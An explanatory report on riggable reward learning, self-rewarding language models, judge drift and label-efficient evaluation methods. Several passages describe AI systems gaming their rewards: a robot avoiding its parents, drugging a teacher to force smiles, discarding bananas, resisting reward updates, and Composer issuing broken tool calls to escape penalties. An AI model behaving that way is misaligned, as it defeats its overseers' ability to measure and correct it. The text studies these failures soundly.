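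Armstrong's 2021 post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more natural equivalent, in which a ghost with its own opinion possesses whichever parent the robot asks. The odds of each answer are unchanged, but the answer now depends only on the ghost's opinion, which the robot can't change.

The post also argues that an unriggable process of the first kind is fragile, because it depends on both parents remaining equally likely to say "banker". If the robot finds its father's diary and lowers its estimate that he will say "banker" to 30%, asking him is worth 3.4 on average and asking the mother is worth 5.0. The robot therefore walks to the mother, and the process has become riggable. Finding the ghost's diary would change both estimates equally.

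### Asking what would have happened

Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the designers replace "what the process concludes" with "what it would have concluded if the agent had followed a fixed default policy". With π₀ as the default policy, the new rule is

P(R | μ, η) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward written on a note in an envelope. If someone wrote the note an hour ago, the agent can't affect the reward. If the reward is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the reward is whatever the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but doing so doesn't affect the reward.

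In their experiment the default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer became the correct one by definition.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary robot, own score | Ordinary robot, judged by the mother's answer | Counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, 50% each | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
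| Always the same, 50% each | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the third row, the ordinary robot asks its father only because he is closer, and half the time it gets the wrong career by its mother's standard. An unriggable process can therefore still go badly wrong.

The comparison favours the counterfactual robot because the designers used its own rule as the standard. If they had wanted the father's opinion, the ordinary robot would have scored 5.2 in the third row and the counterfactual robot 2.25. With this method, the designers must still decide whose answer counts, and they must do so in advance. The agent learns nothing if they choose a default policy that never asks anyone.

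The agent must also predict events that did not happen, which is easy on a 12-square grid but hard when those events involve people. It may also ignore a correction prompted by its actual behaviour, because the person making it would have had no reason to do so under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the ability to correct the agent later conflicts with the guarantee against rigging.

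### Objections on the Alignment Forum

A commenter on an AI safety forum argued that these properties still permit the manipulation they seem to rule out. Suppose the designers fix the reward in advance as how much a human teacher smiles. The agent has nothing left to learn about its reward, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can still drug the teacher to make them smile. The commenter is right, but the example shows a bad choice of reward function, not a fault in how the agent learned it. Armstrong and colleagues concede a related point in their conclusion, that even "ask a parent" requires a definition of "ask" and "parent".

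Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, instead attributed the problem to a flawed rule for inferring reward. In his example, Alice has a real preference between apples and bananas, and the robot infers that she prefers whichever fruit she eats. Apples are easier for the robot to pick up, so it throws the bananas away, watches her eat an apple, and infers a reward function that is easy to satisfy. In his view, training improves the robot's actions but doesn't correct the rule, so the robot learns to exploit it.

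Shah would train both together. In an assistance game, the robot's reward depends on what the person actually wants. The robot doesn't know this, so it gains by gathering good evidence. Shah adds that the approach can still fail if the robot starts with wrong assumptions about how behaviour reveals preferences. Armstrong had similarly written in 2017 that such games were free of bias in principle but not in practice.

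In a comment on Armstrong's earlier post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Shah had proposed a simpler solution: the agent would choose each action by its current estimate of the reward and update the estimate only afterwards. Armstrong replied that the estimate itself depends on the agent's past actions. Such an agent also has no reason to bias or improve its estimate. In the grid, with equal weight on both careers, the robot takes the money for 4.9 and never asks anyone, so someone else has to ask the questions. If the agent foresees that it will later pursue a different reward, it may also try to prevent the update.

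A deeper objection is that there may be no fixed fact to learn. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2017 post *uninfluenceable agents*, one commenter suggested that people build their ultimate values by reflecting over time, so they do not exist when the agent starts. Another replied that the values must already be implicit in how a person's brain works, or the person would have no reason to care where the reflection leads. Armstrong answered that modest preferences would come out the same under many counterfactuals, while views about the long-term future depend heavily on the details. For those views, the choice of default policy largely determines what the agent will learn.

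### Language models that grade themselves

In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a system whose reward changes as it trains. They argued that human judgement may limit what a reward model can teach, and that a frozen reward model can't improve during training. They therefore used one model both to answer and to judge:

1. Train a model on a small set of human-written examples of answering and grading.
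2. Have it write new instructions and several answers to each.
3. Prompt it to grade its own answers, and pair good ones with worse ones.
4. Train on the pairs with DPO, then repeat from step 2 with the new model.

After three rounds of training, a Llama 2 70B model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also became better at grading. A successor method, meta-rewarding, adds training pairs for the grading itself. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), it improves both answering and grading more effectively.

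Judge drift means that the judge's grades for the same answers change as training proceeds. The drift was an improvement for Yuan and colleagues, but a model's own grades can't show whether it is. Take these invented average grades, from before and after one round:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| New answers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The model's grade for its own work rises by 1.4 points. By the old judge's scores, the work improved by only 0.5, and the other 0.9 comes from the change of judge. Even the 0.5 may not be a real improvement if the old judge was already biased towards, say, long answers. DPO uses only the ranking of the two answers in a pair, so if the judge's scores all rise equally, they mislead developers but don't affect training. Drift distorts training when it changes the ranking, for example when the judge gives more weight to length than before.

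In an extreme version, the model's own probabilities serve as the grades. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the reward

r_t(y | x) = ln π_t(y | x)

where π_t is the model at round t. The average of this reward over the model's own answers is minus the entropy, so raising it has the same effect as Grandvalet and Bengio's penalty on uncertain predictions. Suppose each round fully maximises the reward minus the KL divergence from the current model. With two possible answers, the odds then square every round, and an answer that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and 96%. As with majority votes, this helps only if the answers the model already favours tend to be better.

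Several methods aim to stabilise the training loop without an outside judge. A self-rewarding model has more than one measure of quality, such as the grade it writes and the implicit reward that DPO defines, and these can disagree. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports gains from making such measures consistent. But consistency does not remove a bias the measures share, such as a bias towards longer answers. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones by using past and future versions of the model, so a pair no longer depends on a single version.

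### Judges that stay the same

A frozen judge can't drift, because nothing the model writes can change how it grades. The model can still learn to exploit any faults the judge has, as the agent in the smile example did.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models against 12 different judges and concluded that training tolerates many grading errors. But answers to legal and financial questions grew longer under every judge tested on them. The average rose from about 1,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) for law and 2,400 for finance to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end, 35% to 96% of answers hit the limit and were cut off. In a finance run with GPT-OSS 120B as judge, that share rose from 9% to 96%.

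Answers also grow longer when the judge is a separate model, so growing length is weak evidence of judge drift. It also doesn't prove that all the judges favoured length for its own sake, because the runs shared a reward design and had no effective penalty for moving away from the starting model. A reward that gives points for each item covered would favour long answers under any judge. In one run, average answer length instead fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49, and the model scored below its untrained baseline.

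Removing a known bias from a judge is also difficult. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a correction to reward models that had supposedly learned not to favour length, but it did not reduce the correlation between an answer's length and its reward. In four comparisons, the rank correlation was 0.27 to 0.47 before the correction and 0.31 to 0.50 afterwards, and at least one of the increases was statistically significant. Some correlation is legitimate, because a longer answer can be more complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias at a time redirects training pressure towards others.

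### How far the formal model applies

Self-rewarding training is influenceable under Armstrong and colleagues' definitions, because the final judge depends on the answers the model wrote during training. It is also riggable if some ways of answering would shift the judge in a particular direction on average, which seems very likely. Freezing the judge removes both problems.

The two cases differ in what training maximises. Let S_θ(y) be the grade that a model with parameters θ gives to answer y. The model's average grade for its own work is

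J(θ) = E[S_θ(y)], with y drawn from the same model

A change in θ can raise J by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. The robot's objective V includes both effects. Self-rewarding training computes the grades with the current model and holds them fixed during the update, so the update follows only the first effect and doesn't reward an answer for making the next judge more lenient. This is close to Shah's proposal to act on the current estimate. It removes the direct incentive to steer the reward, but the reward can still drift because answering and grading use the same parameters. The results about sacrificing reward and refusing to learn assume an agent that maximises V, so they don't apply to this kind of training.

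The formal model applies when the score for an action includes that action's effect on later scoring, whether or not the agent plans ahead and foresees the effect. Armstrong and colleagues trained their robot with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move by trial and error over repeated episodes. The robot learned to avoid its parents because avoiding them had scored well, much as Composer learned to issue broken tool calls when these escaped a penalty.

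Developers could create this condition by accident. Suppose they train several self-rewarding models and keep the one that grades itself highest. One model gives itself 7.4 and gets 6.5 from a fixed outside judge, while another gives itself 7.1 and gets 6.9. The developers would keep the first, and repeating this would select for lenient judging even though no single training update rewarded it. Choosing by the outside judge's grades would favour the second model and stop selecting for lenient self-grading, but any bias in that judge would still affect the choice.

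## Measuring such a system with a limited number of trusted labels

Developers who use an outside judge to choose between models avoid favouring those that grade their own work leniently, but they can detect bias in the judge only with gold labels. Gold labels are expensive, so developers may be tempted to reuse the ones a system requested during training, but the resulting score can be badly wrong even if every label is correct.

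Suppose a classifier will receive 10,000 inputs. It gets 60% of the 1,000 hard ones right and 98% of the 9,000 easy ones, for a total of 9,420 correct answers and a true accuracy of 94.2%. An active learner that selects mostly hard inputs has collected labels for 400 hard ones and 100 easy ones. On these, the classifier gets 240 + 98 = 338 out of 500 right, or 67.6%. A system that keeps only high-confidence inputs would overestimate accuracy instead, giving 98% if its labelled set contained only easy inputs.

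Weighting each group by its true size restores the right figure:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 98% = 94.2%

Weighting works only if the labelled inputs are a random draw within each group. If the learner had picked the 400 most confusing hard inputs, and the classifier got 40% of those right, the weighted accuracy would be 92.2%. Weighting can't help with a group that has no labels. If the classifier trained on these labels, its score on them is probably too high however the developer weights them.

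### The audit sample

An audit sample of gold-labelled inputs, drawn at random and kept out of training, avoids all three problems. The sample has to be drawn from all the inputs the system will receive, which for a spam filter includes messages in the junk folder. User ratings of the kind OpenAI collected in its A/B tests of ChatGPT can't replace this sample, because approval is a proxy for quality and many users never rate anything.

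If the measured accuracy is p and the sample has n labels, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 trusted labels and a measured accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09/400), or 2.9 percentage points, so the true accuracy probably lies between 87% and 93%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The number of inputs the system handles hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

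Some deployed systems have collected labels in nearly this way. Hotmail polled volunteers every day, although an audit would also have to keep their answers out of training. Monedo approved 1,967 loans at random, which served as an audit of the applicants it normally rejected.

### Rare failures

If a failure affects one input in 1,000, a random sample of 400 will contain no example of it 67% of the time. About 3,000 labels are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 61,000 to estimate the failure rate to within a quarter of its value. A sample of 400 with no failures rules out only rates above about 0.75%.

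Targeted sampling finds such failures with far fewer labels. Suppose 100,000 inputs contain 100 failures, and an automatic filter, such as a keyword list or disagreement with a second model, flags 2,000 inputs that include 80 of the failures. Labelling 300 random flagged inputs would find about 12 failures, whereas labelling 300 random inputs from the whole collection would find 0.3 on average.

The other 20 failures are spread over 98,000 unflagged inputs. If a developer labels 100 of those inputs and finds no failures, there could still be up to 2,900 failures among the 98,000. A filter is therefore useful for finding examples to fix, but it is a poor way to show that failures are rare. It also depends on the developer knowing roughly what to look for. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments treated only 2% of its simulated users badly, and a filter that didn't pick out those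 users would have been of little use.

### How a reused sample wears out

An audit sample becomes less reliable as developers keep using it to make decisions. Suppose a company scores 20 checkpoints on the same 400 labels and releases the best. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 90% and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 92.8% on average. Checkpoints of one model share many mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller. But the next 20 checkpoints all start from the winner, so some of its chance advantage on those labels carries over into later choices. The same problem applies to the gold labels that Shafayat and colleagues used to decide when to stop self-training, which is why the scores on other test sets mattered.

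*The reusable holdout* (Google Research, 2015) describes the general problem, which statisticians call adaptivity. A standard significance test doesn't correct for the many analyses a researcher could have chosen to run or leave out. If someone picks variables by looking at the data and then tests a model on the same data, the result will look more significant than it is.

The damage may be smaller in practice than this suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over 100 contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly scored their models on one test set and were finally ranked on a separate set used once. Overfitting is a greater risk with small samples, though. In the example with 20 checkpoints, the inflation would be 2.8 points with 400 labels and 0.28 with 40,000.

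The simplest safeguard is to draw a fresh random batch for each important decision and use it once. Adding inputs that the latest model got wrong to the old sample is not a substitute, because it makes the sample non-random. Some benchmarks alternate between training models and collecting inputs those models get wrong, but *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on these benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

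### Active testing

Random sampling spends most of its labels on inputs the system handles easily. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, proposed choosing test inputs by how much they are likely to contribute to the loss:

1. A second model, the surrogate, estimates the probability of each possible label for every input in the test pool.
2. Comparing these estimates with the tested model's answers gives an expected loss for each input.
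3. The developer draws inputs with probability proportional to expected loss and gets gold labels for them.
4. The LURE weights then undo the over-selection when the developer averages the losses.

Without the weights, the method overstates the error, as in the 67.6% example. The rule also differs from those that suit training, such as BALD, which gives a score of zero to an email that half its recipients want and half don't. That email matters for testing because the filter will be wrong about it half the time.

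With ensembles of networks as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random choice for the same precision on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Using the tested model as its own surrogate is risky, because examples it gets confidently wrong then have a low expected loss and are rarely chosen for labelling. For one network trained on only 250 clothing images, this gave worse estimates than random choice. The best surrogate for that network was a random forest, a quite different kind of classifier that takes little compute, apparently because it made different mistakes.

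LURE still requires every input to have some chance of selection, so Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability. In the example with 10,000 inputs, if hard inputs were never drawn, the error rate would appear to be 1.8% instead of 5.8%.

### Active testing on language models

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation active testing needs enough to make it practical for large models. The surrogate is a language model that has a few labelled examples in its prompt and isn't retrained as new labels come in. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked for a target ten times its size. Across four text classification tasks, the estimation error was typically 32% lower than when the examples to label were chosen at random.

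The method failed in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter model was the surrogate for testing itself on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues checked the 45 reviews with the highest loss and found that 75% of their ground-truth labels were wrong. Removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. A likely reason is that the surrogate and the target were both confident in the right answer, so these reviews were very unlikely to be sampled, but any that were sampled had both a huge loss and a huge weight. The method worked on the same data with the smaller surrogate.

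A developer runs such a test once, so they need to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses already collected. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs once there were 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee, and it can't account for a high-loss input that the test never drew.

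The savings also depend on how well the surrogate separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it contains only the classifier's error rates on two groups, 40% on hard inputs and 2% on easy ones. Drawing in proportion to expected loss then puts 69% of 500 labels in the hard group. About three of the easy inputs drawn will be mistakes, each with a weight of 2.9. Chance variation in that small number widens the margin to about ±2.0 points, the same as for a plain random sample of 500.

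Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tested two adapted versions of LURE on models that write out full answers instead of choosing a label. Neither version beat random choice on any of four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues blame the weights, which become very large where the surrogate is confident and the target is wrong. The choice of error measure may also matter. Kossen and colleagues and Berrada and colleagues report the median squared error, which a few wildly wrong estimates barely affect, while Liu and colleagues report the mean, which such estimates can dominate.

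### Neyman allocation

Their alternative goes back to a rule for surveys by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The developer divides the inputs into groups, samples at random within each, and weights the results by group size. The most precise estimate comes from giving group h a number of labels

m_h ∝ N_h · σ_h

where N_h is the size of the group and σ_h the standard deviation of the loss within it. For right-or-wrong answers, σ_h is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.49 for the hard group and 0.14 for the easy one. The products are 490 and 1,260, so 28% of the labels go to hard inputs. These are the margins for 500 labels:

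| How the 500 labels are divided | Hard | Easy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learner's choice, weighted by group size | 400 | 100 | ±2.5 points |
| Plain random draw | about 50 | about 450 | ±2.0 points |
| In proportion to group size | 50 | 450 | ±1.8 points |
| Neyman allocation | 140 | 360 | ±1.5 points |

A plain random draw would need about 890 labels to match the last row. The active learner's choice does worst because it leaves only 100 labels for the group that makes up 90% of the inputs.

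In practice nobody knows σ_h before labelling. Liu and colleagues have a small surrogate model answer each question ten times and sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary. Let p_h be the average share of answers that match the most common one. They then use

m_h ∝ N_h · (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

The square root is never more than 0.5, so apart from rounding, no group is sampled at more than 1.25/0.75, or 1.67, times the rate of another. The constant thus keeps any weight from becoming extreme. If the surrogate poorly predicts which items are hard for the target, the estimate is less precise but still right on average, because the draw within each group is random.

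| Benchmark | Labels needed, random | Labels needed, Liu and colleagues | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, academic subjects | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder reasoning | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench, questions about images | 80 | 68 | 15% |

Better allocation would improve the method only slightly. On MMLU-Redux, its mean squared error averaged 83.7% of the error from random choice, and the ideal allocation for the same five groups would have reached 82.8%. The method requires answers that a program can extract and check, and a surrogate that takes much less compute to run than the target.

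Picking the best of several models can take fewer labels than measuring how well one of them performs, because only the differences between the models matter. The system in *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) mostly requests labels for prompts on which the candidate models disagree, and it needed up to 72% fewer labels than competing methods. It never requests a label when all the candidates give the same answer. This doesn't harm the ranking, but it leaves mistakes that every candidate makes undetected.

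### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can also let a model label everything and use the gold labels to measure how wrong it is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources like this:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(x̃_i) − (1/n) · Σ [f(x_i) − y_i]

Here f is the model's label and y the gold label. The first sum runs over N inputs without gold labels, and the second over n randomly drawn inputs that have them. The second term is the model's average error, and subtracting it removes the bias.

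Suppose a judge model marks 10,000 of a chatbot's answers and accepts 95.0% of them. Experts and the judge both mark another 400 random answers. The experts accept 364 (91.0%) and the judge 384 (96.0%), so the judge is too generous by 5.0 points. The corrected estimate is 95.0 − 5.0 = 90.0%. Its 95% margin is

1.96 · √(Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N)

The first variance depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If the judge accepted 30 answers that the experts rejected and rejected 10 that they accepted, the margin is ±3.1 points. The experts' 400 labels alone would give ±2.8, so using the judge makes the estimate slightly less precise. If the judge wrongly accepted only 6 answers and wrongly rejected 2, the margin would fall to ±1.5, about the same as 1,400 expert labels alone would give.

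Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on existing scientific data. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 gold labels with it and 449 without it. Detecting deforestation in the Amazon took 21 instead of 35. The smallest proportional reduction was in a test on gene expression, which took 764 labels instead of 900. In every test, treating the model's predictions as true gave an interval that did not contain the right answer.

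The gold-labelled inputs must come from the same population as the rest, and the labelling model must not have trained on them. If it has trained on them, f − y will be close to zero on those inputs and the correction will be too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) gives a valid version of the method for developers who need the same gold labels for training and correction. *PPI++* (2023) adapts the method to the quality of the predictions, so poor predictions no longer widen the interval.

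A system's own pseudo-labels can't help measure its accuracy in this way, because every answer counts as correct when compared with them. This means f is always 1, and the formula reduces to the accuracy on the gold labels. To help, the pseudo-labels have to come from a judge that sometimes disagrees with the system.

### Judges no better than the model

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many gold labels such a judge can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the gold ones, n gold labels used with the judge are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) gold labels used alone. When the judge agrees with the gold marks no more often than the tested model is right, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the gold labels. The limit holds for every unbiased method that draws its gold labels at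 random and treats the judge as a black box.

The gain is often much smaller than that. The generous judge in the example agrees with the experts on 90% of answers, but ρ² is only 0.04, and even the best correction would make 400 gold labels only as useful as about 417. Most answers are correct and the judge accepts nearly everything, so it often agrees with the experts even though it is not very good at spotting errors. On two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that gains stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit is higher for tasks that are easier to check than to do. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the number of gold labels needed by up to a factor of four.

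Without correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets those 80 right and 10 more. The judge marks a model wrong wherever their answers differ, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is more accurate.

A judge's bias can also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the mix of "accept" and "reject" worked examples in a judge's prompt could inflate reported accuracy but did not lower it. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, though the judge remained unreliable on individual answers. The experiment covered one pair of models with single runs. The estimate in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for the judge's rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting answers, which can vary between kinds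 of answer.

### Which faults each method finds

| Method | Selection bias | Wrong pseudo-labels | Cases the system avoided | Errors shared by the gold labellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the system's own labelled set | Missed | Missed if they are in the set | Missed | Missed |
| Gold labels weighted by group size | Corrected between groups only | Found where gold labels exist | Missed | Missed |
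| Audit sample | Prevented by the random draw | Found unless rare | Found if the draw includes them | Missed |
| Active testing | Corrected if every input has a chance | Found, but slowly where the surrogate makes the same mistake | Found if the pool includes them | Missed, and can upset the weights |
| Neyman allocation | Corrected | Found unless rare | Found if the pool includes them | Missed |
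| Prediction-powered inference | Corrected if the gold subset is random | Found unless rare | Found if the pool includes them | Missed |

A method can find avoided cases only if the pool it samples from includes them. An audit of Composer that sampled completed edits would have missed the tasks on which Composer broke its tool calls or asked a needless question, while a sample of user requests would have included them. To include its avoided cases, a lender has to lend to people it would normally reject, because no expert can say for certain whether they would have repaid.

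Every method in the table treats the gold labels as the truth. More labels help if labellers make independent mistakes. When labellers are unreliable, according to the Max Planck Institute's summary, the best approach for benchmarking is to get one label each for many inputs instead of several for the same input. More labels don't help if the labellers share a misconception, especially one the system has learned from them.

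Rechecking only the cases where the system and the gold label disagree can inflate measured accuracy further. Suppose a system is right on 360 of 400 inputs, so its true accuracy is 90%. The gold labels are wrong on 20 inputs, and the system makes the same mistake on 16 of those. Its measured accuracy is then 372 out of 400, or 93%. If an expert rechecks the 28 disagreements, four more answers turn out to be right and the figure rises to 94%. Berrada and colleagues' search for wrong labels was similarly one-sided, because it covered only reviews with a high loss. To find the shared mistakes, the expert also has to recheck some cases where the system and the gold label agree. A random 100 of the 372 agreements would contain about four of the 16 shared mistakes.
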